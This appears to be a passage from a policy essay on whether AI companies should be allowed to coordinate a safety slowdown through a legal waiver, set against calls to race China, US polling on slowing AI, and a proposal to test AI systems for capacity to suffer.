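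Some critics of the companies distrust the waiver for other reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies from competition. But without some legal way to coordinate, each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. A waiver that covered only safety measures, with the government present at the talks and the agreements published, would reduce both problems.

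Many powerful people still want to go faster. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the companies' agreement a rare moment but notes that other forces still push for acceleration. Matthew Barnett favors speed for the sake of the lives and prosperity of people alive today. Politicians more often talk about beating China. Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow its rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both men and reply that the United States might lose such a race, that the race could lead to war, and that the winner might lose control of its AI. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders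 could help to start a race by trying to beat China.

Polls in the United States generally find more support for slowing AI down than for speeding it up, but people can favor a slowdown because they fear extinction, fear for their jobs or dislike chatbots. Favoring a slowdown also doesn't mean they would accept a later cure for a parent's dementia.

Hardly anyone in this debate mentions extreme suffering in animals or artificial minds. If companies negotiate a slowdown for the sake of survival, they could include tests of whether their systems can suffer, at little extra cost, but someone in the negotiations would have to ask for them.
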